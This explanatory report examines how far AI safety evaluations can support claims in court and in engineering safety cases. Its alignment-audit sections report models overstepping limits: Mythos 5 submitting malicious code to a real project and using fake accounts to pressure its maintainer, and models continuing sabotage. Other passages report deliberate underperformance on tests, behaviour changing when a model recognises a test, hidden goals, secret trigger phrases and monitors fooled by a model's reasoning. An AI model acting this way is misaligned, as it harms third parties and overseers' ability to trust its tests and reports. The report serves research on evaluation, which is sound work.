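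Skilled testers often cannot fix their plans in advance, because they choose each prompt after seeing the last answer. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to control the error rate in such tests. The auditor in effect places bets that the system performs badly on particular kinds of input. If the system performs well enough on every kind of input, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the auditor's stake has at most a 5 percent chance of ever growing twentyfold, no matter when the auditor stops. In some of the paper's experiments, about 20 observations were enough to reach a conclusion.

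A system can also pass such an audit because the auditor bet badly. Zhou and colleagues prove that passing an audit with a large enough budget certifies the whole system if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any sizeable weakness. They warn against general claims of robustness when the auditor is weak.

### Testing for several dangers at once

Developers usually test for many dangers, which gives them more chances to be wrong. Suppose a model has ten dangerous abilities, each exactly at its limit, and each separate test has a 5 percent chance of missing the ability it checks for. There is then about a 40 percent chance that at least one test wrongly clears the model. The Bonferroni correction, one of two that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply, divides the permitted chance of error by the number of tests, so each of the ten may be wrong only 0.5 percent of the time. At a harm rate of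 1 percent, the developer would need 528 clean prompts for each ability instead of 299. The other correction, named after the statistician R. J. Simes, is less strict because it considers the strength of the results as a group.

A developer that publishes ten separate findings and wants all of them to be right needs to correct for multiple tests. The ordinary 5 percent limit on each test is enough if the developer's only claim is that the model lacks all ten abilities, and it makes that claim only when every test is clean. That claim is false only if the model has at least one of the abilities and the test for that ability missed it, so the procedure clears a bad model at most 5 percent of the time. This limit does not apply to the probability that all ten findings are true, which still falls as the number of findings grows.

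### General abilities and rules without exceptions

Some safety claims cover every input, while others cover an average over many inputs. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) proves results about both kinds.

The results for averages are fairly encouraging. Suppose a developer wants to know a model's error rate in several settings, such as hospitals, schools and banks. If the settings have nothing in common, the developer has to test each one separately, and the number of tests grows in proportion to the number of settings. If they overlap, the developer can use one shared set of tests for all of them, giving each result more weight in the settings where that kind of input is more common. The number of tests then depends mainly on how much the settings overlap, and adding more settings increases it only slowly. The method fails for a setting full of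 inputs that the shared tests rarely include, because the estimate would depend too heavily on a few results.

Wu and colleagues prove that testing a system from the outside generally cannot establish that it follows a rule with no exceptions. Their argument uses simple circuits that answer yes or no to each input. One circuit never fails, while another fails only on a small block of consecutive inputs at a random position. A tester whose queries all miss the block sees the same answers from both. If each input is 40 bits long, there are about 1.1 trillion possible inputs. If the block contains 1,001 of them, a tester who makes 270 million queries still has at least a 75 percent chance of missing it.

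The same tester could truthfully report that failures are extremely rare on average. That average is enough for assessing accidental harms, but an attacker who knows where the block is can target it. A real example would be a model that misbehaves only when it sees a secret phrase.

Wu and colleagues expect similar limits for language models but have not proved them. The result also applies only to testers who cannot look inside the system and know little about its structure. For some simple families of functions, any error affects half of all inputs, so a few random tests would expose it. If developers could show that their models' failures must be similarly widespread, the same number of tests would prove much more.

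### What the developer can claim about the 520 prompts

A developer could defensibly say, "This version of the model gave no harmful output on 520 single prompts from a named source. If the prompts are independent and our scoring misses nothing, the harm rate on similar prompts is below 0.57 percent, with 95 percent confidence." The developer could add that it has strong evidence against a harm rate of 1 percent or more on such prompts. It should also report how many responses it sampled for each prompt, how similar the prompts were, how the test performed on a positive control and how many other tests it ran.

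The developer could not claim that harmful output never happens, that the model resists determined attackers or that it is safe to release. At the upper bound, a million similar prompts would produce about 5,700 harmful outputs. If repeated attempts were independent, someone who tried 200 times would have about a 68 percent chance of getting at least one harmful output.

The result also supports no useful claim about a catastrophic harm that might occur once in 100,000 prompts, because a model with that harm rate would pass the test 99.5 percent of the time. For such harms, Kaur recommends that developers say openly that no feasible number of clean prompts can certify the model, and state what other evidence they are relying on.

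## Which evaluation methods would pass a court's reliability test

When no feasible number of clean prompts can rule out a harm, a developer needs other evidence, such as a failed attack by experts, a trial with human volunteers or an examination of the model's internal workings. Courts have hardly begun to rule on the reliability of AI evaluations, so the best guides are the rules for expert testimony and the history of forensic science. They suggest six questions:

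- Has anyone tried the method on cases where the right answer was known?
- How often was it wrong?
- Are there written standards for carrying it out?
- Can other people repeat it and get the same result?
- Does it measure what the claim is about?
- Did the testers apply it properly to this model?

The fifth question is about what researchers call construct validity. A chemistry quiz has poor construct validity as a test of whether someone could make a weapon, because making one also takes materials and practical skill.

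A method can do well on these questions when it is used to show that a model has an ability and badly when it is used to show that the model lacks it, because a success is stronger evidence of an ability than a failure is of its absence. Plaintiffs will often want to prove that the model has the ability, while a developer defending a release needs to show that it doesn't, which is harder with nearly every method.

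### A measurement that failed: watermark detection

Some language models leave a watermark in their text by slightly favouring certain words, so that software can recognise it as AI-written. The EU's AI Act and a California law both require this general kind of marking. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, tested whether the detectors are good enough for use in court. They generated 30 texts with each of three watermarking methods and ran the matching detector on them. Then they had a small model paraphrase the texts, kept the rewrites that preserved the meaning, and ran the detector again.

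| Watermark | Watermarked texts detected | Unmarked texts wrongly flagged | Detections lost after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 9 of 30 | 0 of 237 | 100 of 100 |
| Unigram | 5 of 30 | 0 of 237 | 41 of 41 |
| SynthID-Text | 6 of 30 | 10 of 184 | 58 of 59 |

Tamim and Khan concluded that all three methods satisfy only two Daubert factors, testability and peer review. The methods have no stable error rates or forensic standards, and only the research community accepts them. The detectors gave identical results when rerun, but repeatability alone is weak evidence that a method is accurate. On Tamim and Khan's 60-point scorecard, Unigram reached the pass mark of 40 despite missing 83 percent of its own watermarks. Checklists for AI evaluations will probably pass some unreliable methods too.

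The study is limited by its small models, its short texts (about 50 tokens, where a token is a word or part of one), and its use of an open-source version of SynthID instead of Google's own system. The 41 lost Unigram detections all came from paraphrases of five original texts, so they amount to far fewer than 41 independent trials.

The paper also describes a defence lawyer who paraphrases a prosecutor's text until the watermark disappears, and concludes that this destroys the prosecution's evidence. That seems wrong, because removing a watermark doesn't show that the original text never had one. The strength of the evidence depends on how often the detector flags unmarked text. With KGW, it flagged 30 percent of watermarked texts and, at the upper end of the study's 95 percent interval, 1.6 percent of unmarked ones. A detection is therefore at least 19 times as probable if the watermark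 is there, provided nobody forged it. For SynthID, the same calculation gives less than four. Failing to detect a KGW watermark is nearly worthless as evidence that there isn't one, since it happens 70 percent of the time when the watermark is present. Most safety evaluations are likewise better at showing that something is present than that it is absent.

### Capability benchmarks

Benchmarks are easy to repeat, because anyone with the questions, scoring rule and model can run them again. Their construct validity, or how well they measure what they are meant to measure, is much weaker. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many were presented as measuring broad qualities, such as reasoning, without defining them clearly, and only about 16 percent used statistical tests to compare models.

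A model can also earn points on a benchmark without having the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined a popular test in which AI agents handle airline customers' requests. An agent that did nothing scored 38 percent, because the correct response to some requests was to change nothing. A developer can catch this kind of error with little effort by running the benchmark on a system that certainly lacks the ability and checking that it scores near zero.

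Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that safety benchmark scores often rise as models become generally more capable, so a better score may not reflect any safety work. They also note that a model may deliberately underperform.

A judge should therefore be able to easily admit results from a well-checked benchmark as evidence that a model can do the task it tests. An expert who used a low score to argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability would have to show that better prompting, more computing time or extra tools would not have raised the score.

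### Expert red-teaming

Other testers can verify a successful attack by running it on the same version of the model. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because a different attacker might have succeeded. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks on language models. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they broke most of the 12 more than 90 percent of the time.

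The earlier testers were not necessarily dishonest, and these 12 defences are not a random sample of all safeguards. But the result is close to a measured error rate for the statement "we attacked this defence and it held", and that rate is very high. The result also suggests that a written standard for red-teaming should require attackers who know how the defence works, have time to adapt to it and are rewarded for breaking it.

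Red-teaming also has a construct problem, as Vaccaro and colleagues explain. The exercise usually ends when the model produces harmful content, so it doesn't show whether anyone could use that content or could have found it with a search engine. A successful attack therefore proves that the safeguard can fail, but not that the failure makes anyone more dangerous. If no attack succeeds, an expert could tell a jury who attacked the system, for how long and with what result. But if the expert concluded that the safeguard cannot be broken, a court would probably find the same gap between data and opinion that led to the exclusion of expert testimony in *Joiner*.

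### AI models as graders

Developers who collect millions of a model's answers can't pay people to read them all, so they use another model as a grader to decide which are harmful. Researchers can measure a grader's errors by giving it answers that people have already labelled. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) did this in *Know Thy Judge* and found that changing only the style of the answers could raise the share of harmful ones a grader missed by as much as 24 percentage points. When the researchers altered the answers to deceive the graders, some graders classified every harmful answer as safe.

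Suppose a grader misses 10 percent of harmful answers in its validation study, but 34 percent of those from a new model with a different style. If it flags none of the new model's answers to 520 prompts, the upper bound on the harm rate would be 0.87 percent, but a developer who relied on the validation study would report 0.64 percent. The larger risk is that models may learn to write harmful answers the grader doesn't recognise, because developers train them against the same graders they later use to test them.

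A grader's false alarms are easier to fix than the harmful answers it misses. People can read the answers it flags, which removes most false alarms and leaves solid evidence that the model can produce harm. The missed answers are harder to find because nobody reads the many answers that weren't flagged. A developer can estimate how many were missed by having people read a random sample of the unflagged answers. If all 300 answers in a sample are harmless, the share of harmful answers among the unflagged ones is probably under 1 percent. With only 520 answers in total, people could read them all.

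A developer should also record the grader's instructions and exact version. If the company later retires the grading model, an opposing expert can't repeat the test.

### Randomised trials of how much a model helps

An uplift trial measures how much a model improves people's performance at a harmful task over what they could do without it. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend comparing at least three groups: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the model alone, and people with the model. They divide the performance of people with the model by that of people without it. A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and a ratio of 5 means people did five times as well with the model.

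Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use safer tasks that need some of the same skills. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues registered their plans in advance and randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a task, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

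A rough calculation from the trial's completion counts gives a ratio of 0.8, with an interval from about 0.2 to about 3. The trial is thus decent evidence against a fivefold uplift for novices, but it could easily have missed a doubling. It also used models from mid-2025, so a developer could not cite it as evidence about a much more capable model released in late 2026.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that trials should have a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter. They give fivefold as an example, which seems lenient for a severe harm. They also want developers who claim safety to use equivalence tests, which require them to show that any uplift is below a limit fixed in advance. An ordinary trial starts from the assumption that the model makes no difference, so a small, inconclusive study looks reassuring. The same study would fail an equivalence test, because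 the burden of proof is on the developer.

For a similar reason, they advise against strict corrections for multiple tests. A correction makes it harder to reach a positive finding. In an ordinary uplift trial, a positive finding is that the model helps people do harm, so a strict correction could hide a real danger. A correction does guard against false reassurance when the positive finding is that the model is safe.

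Randomised trials would be the most familiar method to judges, who have seen them in drug cases for decades. The parties would mainly dispute construct validity. A plaintiff would argue that a determined expert gets more from a model than a novice does in a few weeks, and a developer would argue that doing well on a substitute task doesn't show that someone could cause a catastrophe.

### Alignment audits and interpretability

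An alignment audit examines what a model is inclined to do. In *Investigating models for misalignment*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, calls this "a significantly harder scientific problem" than testing what a model is able to do. Auditors observe the model in situations that might tempt it to misbehave. They may also use interpretability methods, which try to read the model's internal activity.

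In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, then asked four teams who did not know the goal to look for problems. Three teams, which had the model's weights and training data, found the goal, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. This is the right kind of experiment for establishing an error rate, but one model and four teams are far too few. A goal that researchers plant may also be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

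Audits of real models have mostly been reassuring. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage in four models, but gave reasons why its tests might miss a model that would commit it. In a later round, UK AISI again found no unprompted sabotage of research. But when it placed models in the middle of sabotage that was already under way, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7 percent of the time, compared with 3 or 4 percent for two other models and 0 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. An auditor who claims that a model doesn't sabotage research therefore has to say which situations the claim covers, because Mythos Preview's result depended on whether the sabotage had already begun.

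An audit can also fail to predict how a model will behave later. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 behaved about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 and better than other developers' models. Anthropic also warned that the model sometimes acted recklessly in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated it was aware of crossing a line. In July 2026 the model went further than it had in any of Anthropic's own tests.

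### When a model recognises the test

UK AISI was measuring Mythos 5's hacking skills on a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. During that run, the model described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the simulation. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm followed.

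*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Mythos 5 would have stopped its attack if it had known the maintainer was real. The researchers went back to the moment before the model submitted the code and added facts to its summary of its earlier work, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then let it continue in a fully simulated environment. With about four added facts, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked separately, that an attack was out of bounds and would harm someone. It still attacked in every replay they observed, even with 16 added facts. When the summary also had a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

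These replays are a serious problem for any evaluation that relies on asking a model what it would do. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said attacking would hurt real people.

Anthropic's replays and UK AISI's gave different results, probably largely because of when in the run they started. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of Anthropic's replays from early points in the run, but in only 13 percent after Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that real people might get hurt. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped in only 5 percent of Anthropic's replays, even when the transcript showed that it was dealing with real developers. UK AISI's replays started when the model was already about to submit its code. An expert would mislead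 a jury by describing only the 13 percent result, or only the replays in which the model always attacked.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
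| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because an attack looked too difficult, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone ahead. Opus 5.5 mostly gave better reasons for not attacking, but the newer Claude models suspected far more often than Mythos 5 that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of its runs.

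Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In 89 percent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra's output stated that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked more freely because it thought nobody could get hurt, in which case the 32 percent overstates how often it would attack in real use.

Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the newer models' improvement, while UK AISI says it can't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised the test (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). On the evidence so far, UK AISI's caution is right. Separating the two explanations would require measuring how much awareness changes behaviour, and cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2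 offers little or no estimate of this. The card does measure how common awareness is. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity linked its awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made.

If the same share of the 520 prompts had been affected and a reviewer excluded those results, about 296 would remain. The upper bound on the harm rate would then rise from 0.57 percent to about 1 percent. Even that bound would be too low if the most dangerous prompts were the easiest for the model to recognise.

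Awareness threatens what the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, writing about forensic science, called validity as applied. The 100 scenarios may be a sound test of Mythos 5 but a doubtful one of Opus 5.5. A judge could reasonably let an expert report both models' results but exclude the opinion that new training had fixed the problem.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model realised it was in one, though developers might argue that this shouldn't count either. Mythos 5 also said its targets were simulated when they were real people, and often gave bad reasons. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI. All the clearly invalid reasons that the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated, which allowed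 the model to continue.

### Formal proof

A mathematical proof covers every input that meets its stated conditions, so it can establish that a system cannot do something, which no amount of sampling can establish. Other people can check the proof by computer.

Proof-finding software can have bugs, however. *SoundnessBench*, which Zhou, Shen and colleagues first released in December 2024, tests for them using neural networks that each break a stated rule on some deliberately hidden input. Any program that claims to prove that such a network obeys the rule must be wrong, and the benchmark exposed bugs in leading programs this way. A developer offering a proof should therefore have a separate, simpler program check it.

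The greater difficulty is deciding what to prove, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a harmful answer. Today's methods also handle much smaller and simpler systems than a frontier language model. Developers can more realistically prove things about the ordinary software around a model. They might prove that a permission system never lets an agent send data outside the company, whatever the model writes. That would be strong evidence for a narrow claim, though it would depend on assumptions about the hardware and the rest of the network. Construct validity would be the main issue in court, since jurors might hear "mathematically proven" and assume that it applied to the whole product.

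Proof can also support the opposite claim, as the search algorithm that Nazeri and colleagues developed does for harmful answers to a chosen prompt.

### Records of real use

Records of what a model has done for its users have an advantage in construct validity, because the claim is usually about real use. A log of a model breaking into a company's computers is excellent evidence that it can do so. If a log shows no incidents, its value as evidence of safety depends on how thoroughly someone looked for them.

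A developer's search of its own records can miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests, which found three cases in which Claude had gained access to outside systems. The scan had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, largely from testing and training. A first stage flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The wider scan found all four known incidents again and no others as serious.

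Finding the four known incidents again is a useful check because it tests the method on cases with known answers. But with only four cases, a scan that misses half of all incidents would still have about a 6 percent chance of catching all of them. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it ran the wider scan. A better check would be to have outsiders plant realistic incidents in the logs and count how many the scan catches.

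A model's own explanations can also mislead the software that reviews its records. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitoring would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier Anthropic incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the July incident was discovered instead when UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. Network traffic is useful partly because it doesn't depend on the model's explanations.

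### When stating the limits is enough

Developers can reasonably answer much of this criticism by pointing out that courts don't require perfect methods. *Daubert* left shaky but admissible evidence to cross-examination, and judges still admit fingerprint comparisons despite a substantial rate of false matches. On this view, an evaluation with known faults should go to the jury as long as the expert states its limits and the other side can challenge it.

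The Supreme Court took this argument very far in *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), ten years before *Daubert*. Texas wanted to execute Thomas Barefoot for killing a police officer, and two psychiatrists who had never examined him testified that he would probably be violent again. The American Psychiatric Association told the Court that such predictions were wrong about two times out of three. The Court allowed the testimony anyway, trusting the adversarial process to expose its weaknesses. Justice Blackmun dissented, partly because cross-examination might not undo the weight jurors gave an expert's prediction. The decision may be the closest legal precedent for testimony about what an AI model is inclined to do, and it gives little reason to rely on the adversarial process to expose unreliable predictions.

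The defence works best for a benchmark or a randomised trial, because the expert can state an error rate or an interval, the opposing side can rerun the analysis, and jurors can understand the criticism that the test left something out. The defence would also apply to the 520 prompts if the expert claimed only the upper bound for similar prompts.

Cross-examination is much less useful when nobody knows the method's error rate. A lawyer can get a red-teamer to admit that a better attacker might have succeeded, but neither of them can tell the jury how likely that is. Similarly, an auditor who found no hidden goals can admit that the model may have recognised the audit, but can't say how likely it is that the audit missed something. The opposing side also needs access to the model, possibly years after the developer has retired it, and enough money to pay someone who can test it. Without these,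 stating the method's limits has little practical effect.

The defence mostly fails outside court because it assumes that an opponent will examine the evidence before anyone acts on it. A customer reading a system card has no opponent to do this for them. A regulator or auditor can fill that role, but only with enough time and access to examine the evidence properly.

The verdicts in this table assume testers applied each method properly. For alignment audits, "can" and "cannot" mean "is inclined to" and "is not inclined to".

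| Method | "The model can do this" | "The model cannot do this" | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability benchmarks | Strong for the task tested | Weak | The task may differ from the claim |
| Expert red-teaming | Strong if others can repeat the attack | Weak | Results depend on the attackers' skill |
| AI graders | Strong if people confirm the flagged answers | Weak unless people also sample the rest | Error rates shift with the style of the answers |
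| Randomised uplift trials | Strong | Fair, but only against large uplifts | Substitute tasks and outdated models |
| Alignment audits and interpretability | Fair to strong for observed behaviour | Weak | The model may recognise the test |
| Formal proof | Strong where available | Strong for the exact property proved | Few safety claims have a mathematical form |
| Records of real use | Strong | Weak | Incomplete logs and missed incidents |

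## What engineers require before calling a system safe

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry have to approve dangerous systems, and their tests also find faults more easily than they rule them out. They usually first decide how often a dangerous failure would be tolerable, then look for evidence that such failures will happen less often than that.

### How engineers set a tolerable failure rate

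IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, divides safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). A safety function is something a system does to prevent harm, such as cutting off the fuel when a boiler overheats. Engineers measure functions that act only in an emergency by their probability of failure each time they are needed, and functions that work continuously by their rate of dangerous failures per hour.

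| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

If a boiler overheats once a year, and its owners can tolerate an explosion once in 5,000 years, the fuel cut-off may fail at most once in 5,000 demands, which requires safety integrity level (SIL) 3. A safeguard that blocks requests for weapon designs also acts on demand. Unlike the cut-off, it faces attackers who look for prompts that get past it. A safeguard that failed once in 100,000 random attempts would still fail about ten times in a million, and skilled attackers would succeed more often than that.

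Aviation's best-known limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the figure as a target of one accident per 10 million hours, divided among an assumed 100 failure conditions that could each destroy an aircraft. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that the limit is less extreme than it sounds. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure.

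Aircraft designers must also plan for failures. *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes a fail-safe concept in which no single failure should prevent a safe landing. Designers usually need to combine two or more techniques to achieve this.

British law adds a duty that can apply even after a system meets its numerical target. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to reduce risks to workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". The meaning of that phrase comes largely from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which a miner died when part of an unsupported roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer may reject a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

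The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, generally treats a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as intolerable. Between those limits and about 1 in a million, employers should keep reducing the risk until the cost of further precautions would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. They might therefore have to take precautions that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject. For example, eliminating a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a £100 million accident would save £10,000 a year on average, but an employer might have to do it even if it cost £20,000 a year.

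### A billion hours without a failure

If an aircraft system may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight, its average time to failure must be about 10 billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long engineers would have to run such a system to expect a single failure. It would take 1.14 million years with one copy, about 114,000 years with ten, and 114 years with 10,000. Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

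Littlewood and Strigini asked what engineers can conclude from a perfect record. If they begin with no view about a program's reliability, and it runs for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 99 percent chance of running another 10 hours without one, but only a 50 percent chance of running another 1,000. To have a 50 percent chance of running another billion hours without a failure, it must already have run for a billion, or about 114,000 years, without one. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one per billion hours takes about three times as long.

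Fixing bugs and extrapolating from the improvement is not enough to show that a system is safe, because the remaining faults rarely show up. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend for one program and found that it would take about 340,000 years to discover the last bug that had to be fixed before the program met the aviation limit.

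A good track record also provides less assurance than people might expect. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that after n successes in n attempts, someone with no earlier opinion should put the probability that the next attempt succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). A developer that has released ten models without a catastrophe could therefore claim about a 92 percent probability that the eleventh will also avoid one, and even that assumes the new model resembles the old ones.

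Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years shrink to about 16 months. AI developers can also run many copies of a model at once, and a million copies would reduce the original figure to just over a year. Developers would still need realistic inputs and a way to judge the answers. Littlewood and Strigini reviewed the debate after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Doubts about the simulation and the program that checks the answers then limit what engineers can claim.

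Aviation authorities dealt with the problem by exempting software from the numerical limit and requiring stricter development practices for more critical programs. Some engineers defend this approach because nobody can demonstrate such a low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini reply that good practice does not guarantee an extremely reliable system. They found it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still disagreed about what following its recommended practices proves. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, even though it also says such testing can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability.

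Littlewood and Strigini would prefer regulators either to refuse approval or to openly set a less strict requirement, as a political decision about acceptable risk. That seems right for AI models too. A developer that cannot show a one-in-a-billion failure rate should not imply that it has done so by following a careful process.

### What 271 million driverless miles can show

Self-driving cars are a useful test of these arguments because one company now has the kind of record that researchers once thought would take decades to build. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, started from the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was no higher. Measuring the fleet's rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles.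 To have an 80 percent chance of showing that its cars were 20 percent safer than human drivers, the fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take 100 cars about 500 years of driving day and night.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. It reports 95 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas, or about 3 instead of 58. The reduction in crashes causing any injury was 82 percent. Kalra and Paddock estimated that showing a 20 percent reduction in injuries would take 161 million miles, so Waymo has driven far enough to demonstrate a much larger improvement.

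Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths alone. At the 2013 death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. A single death would raise the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

Waymo's results also depend on which human drivers and roads are included in the comparison. The human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, and the main comparison excludes motorways. The cars use only pre-mapped urban roads, a limitation that Quartz (2026) reports analysts have raised. The mileage combines many versions of the software, so it is weaker evidence about the newest version. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which Waymo lists as a research partner, reports a similar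 reduction, with 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles.

This is strong evidence that the cars injure fewer people in the places where they operate. But Waymo collected this evidence by carrying passengers on public roads, so the company could not have relied on it when it first released the cars. Waymo says it uses a safety case to decide whether a new version is "safe enough".

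### What a safety case contains

The top-level claim of a safety case is what the developer wants to show, such as that releasing a model does not pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The argument breaks this claim into smaller ones and explains why they together imply it. Evidence such as test results supports the smallest claims, and the scope specifies the version, users and conditions that the case covers.

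Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, work through part of a hypothetical case about AI-enabled cyberattacks of a new kind. The developer claims that it could detect such an attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three smaller claims support this:

- monitoring detects the attack within one day
- staff update the safety case within five more days
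- the company takes the model offline within one day after that

The times add up to seven days only if each step starts as soon as the last one ends. Barrett and colleagues include that assumption as a separate claim so that a reviewer can challenge it. A successful drill supports the claim about taking the model offline, but only if staff would follow the same procedure in a real emergency, when managers might press them to keep the model running.

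Safety engineers call such an objection a defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. If the claim is that the model tested on the 520 prompts never gives a harmful answer, a harmful answer that someone else obtained from the same model would rebut it. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, for example by showing that the scoring program misses harmful answers. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence, even if accurate, does not support the claim. A clean result would not support a claim of safety if the prompts were much easier to refuse than real attacks.

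The search for defeaters also helps a developer choose its next test. If the main remaining doubt is whether a safeguard would resist skilled attackers, a failed attack by experts would do more to resolve it than another set of prompts like those already tested.

### Ten premises at 95 percent

Small doubts accumulate in a safety case, as they do in a lawsuit with several elements. If the conclusion depends on ten independent premises, each with a 95 percent probability of being true, the probability that all ten are true is:

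0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

To reach 95 percent overall, the developer would need about 99.5 percent confidence in each premise.

Premises in an AI safety case are often not independent. For example, several may assume that the model did not recognise its tests, and would probably fail together if it did. If a case has ten premises, each with a 95 percent probability of being true, and all ten are true or false together, the probability that all are true is 95 percent. If no two can be false at once, their 5 percent probabilities of being false add up, and the probability that all are true is only 50 percent. A reviewer who knows nothing about how the premises are related can therefore conclude only that this probability is between 50 and 95 percent.

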